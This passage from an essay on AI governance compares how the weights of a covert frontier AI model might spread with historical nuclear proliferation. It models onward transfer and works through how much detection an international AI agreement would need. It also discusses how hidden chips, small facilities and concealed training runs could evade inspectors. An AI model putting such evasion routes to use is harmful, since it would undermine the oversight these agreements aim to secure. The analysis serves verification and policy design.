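A thief with one stolen model gets only part of this benefit. Much of the fall in running costs comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, which the thief does not have. The stolen model becomes cheaper to run only as chips and the software for running it improve. Epoch AI's figures suggest such a gain. In a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run almost twice as many agents.

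People who have stolen nothing also benefit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests. For many purposes, then, stealing weights gives only a short head start over waiting for a free model. The head start is longer if the alternative is to train one. If the fourfold trend holds, a group with $16 million would have to wait three years to train its own version of today's billion-dollar model, but could run a stolen copy within days.

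## Would one covert AI success spread faster than a first bomb?

If another party obtained a secret AI project's weights, it could be using the model within days or weeks, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to turn a stolen bomb design into a bomb. It is much less certain that another party would obtain the weights. In the fastest known cases of AI developers catching up with a rival, the rival had sold or announced its model, and a secret project gives outsiders far less to work with.

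### Four steps from one holder to the next

A capability spreads in four steps: others learn that it is possible, someone obtains it, the recipient gets it working, and the recipient passes it on. The table compares these steps for the first atomic bomb, Khan's centrifuges and two kinds of AI model. For the nuclear cases, the time in the last row starts when the recipient had the technology working.

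| Step | American bomb to the Soviet Union | European centrifuges to Pakistan | Public AI model | Secret AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others learn that it can be done | During the project, through spies | No wait, since Europe already used them | On the day of release | Only through spying, a leak or an offer to share |
| Someone obtains it | June 1945, a month before the first test | Designs by 1975, then years of buying parts | At once if the developer publishes the weights; longer to imitate its answers | Hours to copy the weights, after an unknown wait for access |
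| The recipient makes it work | Four years | Just over two years | Days or weeks to run it, given enough chips | Days or weeks to run it, given enough chips |
| The recipient passes it on | Nine years later, to China | Nine years later, to Iran | At once, if it wants to | At once, if it wants to |

The third step shortens the most with AI. Iran took between 12 and 19 years to complete it, depending on the starting date, and Libya never did. A recipient of model weights gets a finished product, though not the means to train the next one.

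The fourth step took nine years in both nuclear cases, and technical difficulty doesn't explain the wait. The Soviet Union had a working bomb in 1949 and Pakistan was enriching uranium in 1978, but each became a supplier only when it had a reason. The Soviet Union had an ally to support, and Khan had surplus parts and partners looking for business. Model weights are easy to copy, but that doesn't give a holder a reason to share them, so this step could still take years. A holder that already has a reason can share the weights immediately, even if it has never managed to run them.

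The first step, outsiders learning of the success, could take longer than it did for the bomb. The United States revealed its success by destroying Hiroshima, but a secret model could be used for years without outsiders noticing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) doubts that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Rivals could monitor the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. This is a good reason to expect them to find a very large project, but they might know about its data centre for years without learning that its models were worth stealing, because those signs would not show how capable the models were.

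### How quickly rivals match a public model

The best measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

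The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so measuring it on release day understates the usual gap. On release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. This training made it much better at hard problems. DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. Epoch AI found a similar lag more recently. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its general index of capability.

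The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In an October 2026 study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven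 months older. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind.

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result because the closed models had improved so much in the intervening months. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag of four months corresponded to roughly the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

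These lags show when the best follower caught up by any means, including its own research, published papers, hiring and distillation, so they don't measure how long an onward transfer takes. Other followers took longer or never caught up. The lags also start from a model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that leading models spend months in internal use before release. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could reach gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. If a closed model spends three months in internal use, a follower that matches it three months after release is six months behind.

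### What secrecy takes away

If a project stays secret, outsiders can't query, download or imitate its model. OpenAI hid o1-preview's full chains of reasoning, but DeepSeek's researchers could still read the announcement and question the model, which showed them that the approach worked and how good the results could be. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, DeepSeek might still have built R1, but it would have had less reason to devote its chips to that idea rather than another.

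Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the model, diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap between them each month. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

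With the same numbers but no diffusion, the follower would need about 20 months. This is less than five times as long because the follower's research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to make a forecast, but the calculation suggests that perfect secrecy would delay a capable rival by months rather than decades. Because such a rival would reach the capability independently, its success would not be secondary proliferation.

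Secrecy matters much more for parties that cannot do frontier research. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers several routes to a substitute for a restricted model, including theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, rival releases and independent development. The paper treats the delay as the time until the first route succeeds. If each route succeeds at a steady average rate, the overall rate is the sum of those rates, and closing one route subtracts its rate from that sum.

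Suppose the routes to a public model succeed three times a year on average, so an outsider waits four months on average. If secrecy closes the routes that account for nine-tenths of those successes, the average wait rises to 40 months, and the chance of getting a substitute within a year falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. The rate and the nine-tenths share are invented, and Commey's calculation assumes the routes are independent. In practice, secrecy would also affect the routes that remain open. Thieves do not look for a model they have never heard of, but a state that found out about it might make stealing it a top priority.

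The remaining routes are theft, insiders, gifts to allies and deliberate sale. Two secret projects from the last century show how much the outcome can vary. Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. In 1973, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ shared the idea only with its American counterpart. Three researchers at MIT independently invented the same method in 1977, and Britain did not reveal its own work until 1997.

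The encryption method was short enough to write on a page, but that did not make it leak. Only a few people knew it, and few outsiders would have guessed there was anything to find. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, some of them sympathetic to the Soviet Union. A covert frontier AI project would fall between the two, with perhaps dozens or hundreds of people who could reach the weights or understood the methods. If its secrets leaked as the bomb's did, the recipient would not need four more years of work.

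### Why it might spread quickly

Khan had to buy or make everything he sold, and the network failed to supply Libya's rotors. A seller of model weights can fill any number of orders by copying the same files, and can keep using the model. Even a small payment or diplomatic favour could then seem worthwhile, provided the recipient is not a rival.

The seller of an AI model could also prove that the goods are real, which the intermediary who approached Iraq in Khan's name never did. If the model were well beyond the public frontier, the seller could let a buyer test it on problems that no public model can solve, and hand over the weights only after payment. The buyer might still fear a trap, but would have much better evidence than Iraq had that the offer was genuine.

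A hidden project may also be poorly guarded. It cannot easily bring in outside security experts, and a private one cannot ask the government to vet its staff. If somebody steals the weights, the project cannot report the theft without admitting what it has done. Companies that operate openly have security failures too. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a member of the US government's cost-cutting team accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI. Katzke and Futerman warn that tighter security, with its isolation and intense surveillance, could deter talented researchers from joining.

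A state project could have military protection from the start, which would make theft by outsiders harder but would help less against theft by its own staff. Pakistan's army guarded Kahuta closely, but Khan still sold the technology.

One security weakness can also lead to several thefts. If one intelligence agency can break into a project, others with similar skills probably can too. An agency that discovers a covert model may quietly copy it rather than expose it, much as American intelligence preferred to watch Khan. The discovery would then give another agency the model without stopping the first holder.

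### Why the holder might keep it

A government that expected its model to make it dominant would have little reason to share it, because no customer could pay enough to make up for the lost lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that sufficiently advanced AI could produce new weapons, or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, giving its owner a "decisive strategic advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a version of this view and thinks that even a few months' lead might be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

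Katzke and Futerman think AI could have this effect only if military capability improved extremely fast and the leader could undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that an advanced system might be decisive against a rival with today's AI, but not against one whose system is only slightly behind. It also argues that a huge lead is unlikely as long as states can steal models and know how to use and improve them.

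These are good reasons to doubt that hoarding would bring dominance, but a holder might still hoard if it believed otherwise. A government that wrongly expected to win within a year would keep its weights locked up for that year, and only theft or an insider could spread them.

A holder might go further and use the model to stop others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states that are behind to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner a monopoly on power, for example by corrupting training runs or attacking data centres. A leader with an unusually good hacking model could use the same methods against its followers. The nuclear record gives this idea limited support. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's programme, but did not. Sabotage through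 software would be cheaper and easier to deny than a bombing raid, so a future leader might be less restrained.

Commercial motives can also favour secrecy. AI Frontiers argues that once a model can speed up research, its developer gains more by using it than by selling competitors the same advantage. A holder that wants money or influence can sell the model's answers and keep the weights. It could let an ally use the model on servers it controls, and cut the ally off if they fell out. Khan's customers wanted plants of their own, and once he had delivered the machines he could not switch them off. Selling access is risky for a secret project, because outsiders could use the answers to distil the model and might work out that it exists.

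Finally, only a handful of recipients would have enough computing power to compete at the frontier with stolen weights. But a criminal group that wanted a better hacking tool could run the model on a few servers. A shortage of chips would therefore limit the number of new frontier developers more than the number of parties with a dangerous model.

### Who would play Khan's part?

Khan controlled a complete technology, had his own purchasing channels, wanted money and prestige, and had official protection for decades. An AI seller would need much less. Anyone who can copy the weights has the complete product, no workshops have to make parts for it, and the sale could be over in a day. Many more people could therefore become sellers, and they would be harder to identify because they wouldn't need to make years of suspicious purchases.

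The head of the project would be closest to Khan in rank, but might also be the least tempted to sell. A leader who expects the project to make the country dominant, and expects to share the credit, has a lot to lose. The temptation would grow if the project fell behind or the government pushed its leader aside. Ordinary staff have less to gain from the project's success, and some may think that nobody should have such a model to themselves. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the bomb design out of conviction. An employee with similar motives today could publish the weights, and nobody could count the holders as soon as that happened.

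Governments are more likely to give a model away than to sell it. A government that secretly had one might share it with an ally against a common enemy, much as China helped Pakistan with its bomb. If the government only partly trusted the ally, it would be safer to keep the model on its own servers and give the ally access than to hand over a copy.

A developer that is short of chips has a different motive for sharing its model. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers, since other organisations would run it on theirs. Two years earlier, Kembery had thought giving away such an expensive model would be "financial suicide", or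 at least a great help to competitors. Moonshot's decision shows that a holder can gain from sharing when it cannot meet all the demand itself. A covert project in the same position would not want publicity, but it could trade its weights to a friendly state for chips or time in a data centre. Pakistan apparently made a similar trade with North Korea, giving it centrifuge technology in exchange for missiles.

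The most likely seller is probably someone who stole or bought the model. They have no monopoly to protect, because at least one other party has the same weights. If they cannot train a successor, their copy will only lose value as better models appear, so they have reason to sell early. Khan was in much the same position when he sold Iran the P-1, a copied design that his own laboratory was replacing.

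A seller of model weights would have trouble keeping its customers, because a buyer could offer the weights to others the next day at a lower price. Khan's customers took so long to master what they bought that they could not soon compete with him. The seller of weights might respond by charging the first buyer a very high price, or by choosing buyers who wanted the advantage for themselves. If it chose badly, competition between resellers would drive the price down and make the weights available to people who could not have afforded the original price.

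### A branching example

Let *R* be the average number of further parties to which each holder passes a capability. One covert holder leads to *R* new holders in the first round, *R*² in the second, and so on. After *n* rounds, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ

If *R* is below one, each round adds less than the one before and the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is one or more, the expected total keeps growing until everyone who wants the capability and can get it has it.

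| *R* | Holders after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | None |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 21 | 171 | None |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 | None |

The speed of each transfer does not appear in the formula. Suppose that a round takes one month and *R* is 0.5. After five months there are about two holders on average, and that average will barely rise afterwards. Now suppose that a round takes nine years, as the fourth step did for the Soviet Union and Pakistan, and *R* is 2. Five rounds take 45 years, but by then there are 63 holders. When *R* is below one, faster copying only brings the total to its limit sooner. Raising *R* above one removes the limit.

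Kroenig's list of nuclear transfers gives an *R* of about 0.5, which fits the bomb's slow spread to few states. But that average hides large differences between recipients, since two of the twelve on the list made all the onward transfers. The spread of AI models could be even more uneven. If four in five holders kept a model to themselves and the fifth passed it to ten others, *R* would be 2, but the chain would still die out about 83 percent of the time, usually because the first holder shared nothing. Even if several covert projects stayed contained, the next one could still spread.

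Nobody has publicly documented a covert AI project, so we cannot estimate *R* from known cases. It probably differs from holder to holder. The original project has the strongest reason to hoard and may have the best security, so its *R* could be well below one. A thief with few chips and no hope of dominance has more reason to sell, so its *R* could be well above one. In that case, the first transfer would be unlikely, but later transfers would follow more easily.

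*R* also depends on how long the model remains worth having. Suppose that each holder passes a covert model on once every four years on average, and that public models catch up with it after one year. One holder becomes about 1.3 on average in that time. If an agreement halts public progress for five years, one holder becomes about 3.5 at the same rate. Gan describes a plan for a pause of that length by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The better everyone else kept to such an agreement, the longer a leaked copy of a secret model would be worth stealing or selling.

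## How far does the risk of onward spread raise the stakes of detection?

The argument for stricter detection is a calculation of expected loss, the average harm that a verifier should expect from the violations it misses:

expected loss = *v* × (1 − *d*) × (*D* + *s* × *S*)

Here *v* is the chance that somebody violates the agreement, *d* is the chance that inspectors detect the violation in time, and *D* is the direct loss if they don't. *s* is the chance that the violator's capability spreads to others, and *S* is the further loss if it does.

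In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a violation is 5 percent, the direct loss from a missed violation is 100, and the parties will tolerate an expected loss of 1. Without detection, the expected loss would be 5, so inspectors can miss at most one violation in five, and detection must reach 80 percent. If a missed violation also carries a 60 percent chance of a further loss of 300 from onward spread, the average harm rises from 100 to 280. Inspectors can then miss only one violation in 14, and detection must reach about 93 percent.

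Raising the detection rate from 80 to 93 percent cuts the permitted misses by almost two-thirds. Each extra percentage point of detection also prevents 2.8 times as much harm as before, so the verifier can justify paying 2.8 times as much for it.

| Chance of onward spread | Detection needed if spread costs 300 | Detection needed if spread costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 95% |
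| 30% | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | 93% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.4% |

Nobody knows the chance that a covert AI project's model would spread. If the further loss from spread is 300, even certain spread raises the detection requirement only to 95 percent. The size of that loss matters more than the chance of spread, and it is just as hard to estimate.

A requirement of 93 percent is demanding by nuclear standards. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA counted 90 percent as a "high" detection probability for its accounting of nuclear material, and 20 percent as a "low" one. That accounting covers known material, but an AI agreement would require catching 93 percent of all violations, including those at sites unknown to inspectors.

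The formula may overstate how much detection is needed, because it treats the chance of a violation as fixed. Better detection should discourage some governments from cheating. If it cut the chance of a violation from 5 to 3 percent, an 88 percent chance of detection would be enough in the example with spread.

### The verifier's loss and the violator's gain

Onward spread raises the verifier's loss without necessarily raising the violator's gain. A government considering cheating weighs the gain from success against the penalty for being caught. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 50, it gains on average by cheating unless the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Harm to other countries from a later leak does not affect that decision. The risk of spread can therefore justify more detection even though cheating is no more tempting than before.

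The exception is a violator that expects to profit from spreading the capability, as Khan did. If our imaginary government expected to earn another 50 by passing its model on, its gain would be 150, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 percent to deter it.

An unwanted leak lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a violation, because it ends the violator's monopoly early. If the government expected a leak to halve its gain, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

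A shorter monopoly also reduces part of the verifier's loss. A verifier that fears both that a violator will dominate the world and that its model will soon be everywhere should therefore not add the two worst cases together. If a leak cuts the direct loss from 100 to 40 because the violator loses its lead, the required detection falls only from 93 to 92 percent. But a verifier that mainly fears dominance might put the direct loss at 1,000 without a leak and 400 with one. It would need 98 percent detection if the model never spreads and slightly less if the model has a 60 percent chance of spreading, so the risk of spread gives it no reason to raise the standard.

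Katzke and Futerman argue that higher stakes can reduce the verification an agreement needs. They describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to comply if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is complying. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each state needs to be that the other is complying.

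This result depends heavily on the payoff for cheating alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would not cheat, and if it were above 10, cheating would always be the better choice. A government that expected to control its superintelligence and dominate everyone else would put the payoff that high.

Katzke and Futerman calculate how sure a state must be before it will comply, while the loss formula measures the harm a state suffers when someone else cheats. Inspections good enough to keep both governments in an agreement might still miss too many violations for a third country that a leak would harm.

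### How soon detection has to come

Nuclear inspectors work with a defined quantity of material and a deadline for detecting its diversion. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components if it had already built and tested everything else. In 2001 the agency also listed fixed timeliness goals for detecting the sudden diversion of a significant quantity.

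| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

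The 2022 edition of the glossary still lists the same quantities and conversion times. The IAEA now uses detection time, alongside performance targets it sets for each state, to help plan how often it inspects.

The old goals were least strict where the danger was greatest. A state with everything ready could turn diverted metal into weapon components in ten days, but inspectors had a month to notice the diversion. Inspectors could also meet every deadline and still miss a weapons programme, because the deadlines covered checks on known material, not undeclared plants. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts finds that the IAEA apparently met its timeliness goals during the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work but detected violations in only one.

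For AI, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the time between the end of training and the point when a copy of the weights is out of reach. At the speeds discussed earlier, copying a one-terabyte model takes about two hours. No inspection schedule can be that frequent, so a timely warning has to come before training ends. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare all large training runs in advance. Daley writes that the system "provides information, not a warning" if inspectors find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

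Nuclear monitors faced a similar problem. Allison and Herzog explain that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory where outsiders are unlikely to notice, so monitors concentrate on the production of bomb material, which needs large plants. In AI, the stage to watch is training, since copying a model is almost impossible to see.

The time available to detect a training run depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty from If Anyone Builds It to prevent superintelligence, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the H200. The table assumes that the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

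| H100 chips | Time to reach the draft's limit | Time for a run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 84 minutes | 58 days |

With such a low limit, inspectors could not rely on catching a training run in progress at a site with 10,000 chips, so they would have to find the chips before the run began. Training a far larger model would require either a huge facility or years of work, and either would give inspectors more time.

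Information that comes too late to serve as a warning can still be useful, because a violator may keep its model to itself for years, as the Soviet Union and Pakistan did with their technology. In the invented example, the average harm falls from 280 to 190 if late discovery lets other states halve the chance of onward spread. Those states could seize the chips, threaten penalties for sharing the model and prepare defences against it, though they could never be sure they had found every copy.

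### What outsiders could see beforehand

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. A small facility is harder to find because it looks like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

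So few companies make AI chips that new ones are easier to track than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million or so, 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but 10,000 of them, about 0.2 percent, could reach the draft treaty's limit in three days.

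The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement to halt work on superintelligence, and accepts that some chips would escape monitoring. One of its researchers guesses that these would amount to the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. The researcher hopes the number will be low enough not to matter, and expects it to fall as chips wear out. By the calculation above, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would be enough for a forbidden training run, but far too little to overtake today's leading developers without much better methods.

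Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. There were already about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, so a secret project could hide among them. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10 megawatts today will need about 1 megawatt in five years, even if training methods do not improve.

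Inspectors have a better chance at a site they already know. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) found that a meter outside the chips can recognise training that an operator has hidden among ordinary use of a model. The most effective concealment tested escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it nearly doubled the computing power the training needed. Catching six runs in seven, or about 86 percent, would meet the 80 percent standard in the invented example but not the 93 percent one. This method works only at sites that have a meter.

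Construction gives earlier notice than training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months. But a new building does not show what its owner will do with it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could also miss real progress, because better algorithms do not show up in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though DeepSeek published its work.

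People may be easier to track than algorithms. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to progress. If several dozen of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments would have reason to ask where they had gone. Such disappearances would be a weaker sign of a covert project if AI systems took over most of the research.

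Informants did more than satellites to expose Libya's programme, and they could be at least as important for AI. An insider may know what a model can do, which no power meter can measure. But insiders need a reason to come forward. Veerman lost his job after he reported Khan. The draft treaty would forbid such retaliation and require its members to offer asylum to informants and their families.

Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. Two methods that each catch 75 percent of violations would together catch about 94 percent if they fail independently. In practice, they often miss the same violations. A small project in an ordinary building, for example, uses little power, does not stand out in satellite images and has few employees who might talk.

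### What the treaty drafts provide

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellites, but only five protect whistleblowers and only two would monitor where AI researchers work. Overall, the proposals focus more on known facilities than on finding hidden ones, a weakness they share with early nuclear safeguards.

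The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has unusually detailed provisions on covert projects. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor them. The agency could also demand to inspect a suspected site elsewhere if a majority of its 15-member council approved. The host government would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and during that time officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The article does not mention data connections, although someone could also send a model out over one.

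*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's paper version, describes many of its limits as best guesses that need further study. But the 16-chip limit fits the training limit fairly well, because 16 chips would need about five years to reach it.

The draft covers weights in much less detail, and none of its 15 articles is devoted to protecting them or recovering stolen copies. Members would have no right to see models that others trained, and the agency would have to maintain strong security. But for medium-sized training runs, members would have to give the agency copies of the model on request. Those copies would help inspectors judge what the model can do, but they would also give thieves another place to steal it from. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem because they can measure uranium without creating more of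 it.

The draft would ban or supervise research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Nobody could publish, teach or fund the banned work, so the ban would cover many onward transfers of algorithmic insights. The ban would be hard to enforce. MIRI cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so controls on chips would not have stopped them. MIRI proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside former AI companies, but admits it does not yet have a good definition of the research it wants to restrict.

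### What a higher standard could cost

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

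A verifier can easily ask for too much, as the invented example shows. Suppose that having no agreement would mean an expected loss of 20. Once onward spread is included, an agreement with 80 percent detection would leave a loss of 2.8, and one with 93 percent would leave a loss of 1. If the weaker agreement has a 70 percent chance of acceptance, the stronger one is the better choice only if its chance is above 63 percent. The extra detection therefore justifies only a small added risk of having no agreement.

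Daley expects AI to make this problem worse. To show that a training run is below the limit, a government might have to reveal how many chips it has, how it connects them and which sites do military work. Fear of spying would lead it to restrict access, which would leave more doubt, and opponents at home would use that doubt to demand still more access. AI Frontiers adds that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its methods. A very intrusive inspection could therefore cause some of the spread it was meant to prevent.

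The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, and each grew out of a weaker one. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they have the will. That is sensible, though some violations may have gone undetected. Inspections could also expose fewer secrets. Daley wants systems that separate proof of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected country check what left the building, but says they are unproven against a determined state.

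Detection also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. American and British agencies knew for about three years that Libya was buying centrifuges before they stopped a shipment. The chance of detection in the formula therefore means the chance that inspectors find a violation and other states then stop it. If those states stop nine out of ten of the violations found, inspectors must find 89 percent of all violations for 80 percent to be stopped, and even finding every violation would not raise the share stopped to 93 percent.

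Finke assumes that the members of an AI agreement would be unable to switch off one another's chips, and concludes that the risk to their reputations would be their main reason to comply. The draft treaty, by contrast, allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on AI hardware. Such a threat might deter a government, but it makes false alarms very dangerous. The IAEA usually designed its accounting tests so that an honest party would trigger an alarm in no more than 5 percent of tests. At that rate, if there were a 5 percent chance of a violation and a 93 percent chance of detecting it, slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore lead first to a quick inspection, followed by penalties agreed in advance if the inspectors confirm a violation.

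Protecting weights might be a cheaper way to reduce the harm, but a verifier cannot secure a facility it has not found. If better security cut the chance of onward spread from 60 to 10 percent, the required chance of detection would fall from 93 to about 85 percent. For companies that operate openly, this is a strong argument for moving up RAND's security levels, which would also stop a covert project from starting with a stolen model. In a covert project, however, the violator decides how well to guard its own weights, and the measures that prevent leaks, such as isolated buildings and a small, closely watched staff, also make the project harder to discover.

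The last difficulty is that a large enough imagined loss can justify any standard. If the further loss from spread were 30,000 instead of 300, detection would have to reach 99.9 percent, which no inspection system could guarantee. Opponents of the nuclear test ban argued similarly. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents assumed the conditions that made this easiest, then treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

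Nuclear inspectors' thresholds take cost into account, although many people would prefer stricter ones. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium as its significant quantity, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which its members have been reluctant to pay for.

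The larger loss applies whether or not there are inspections. With a further loss of 30,000, the expected loss would be 905 without any detection and 181 with inspectors who caught 80 percent of violations. The second figure is still far above the tolerated loss of 1, but rejecting the inspections for that reason would leave the expected loss at 905.
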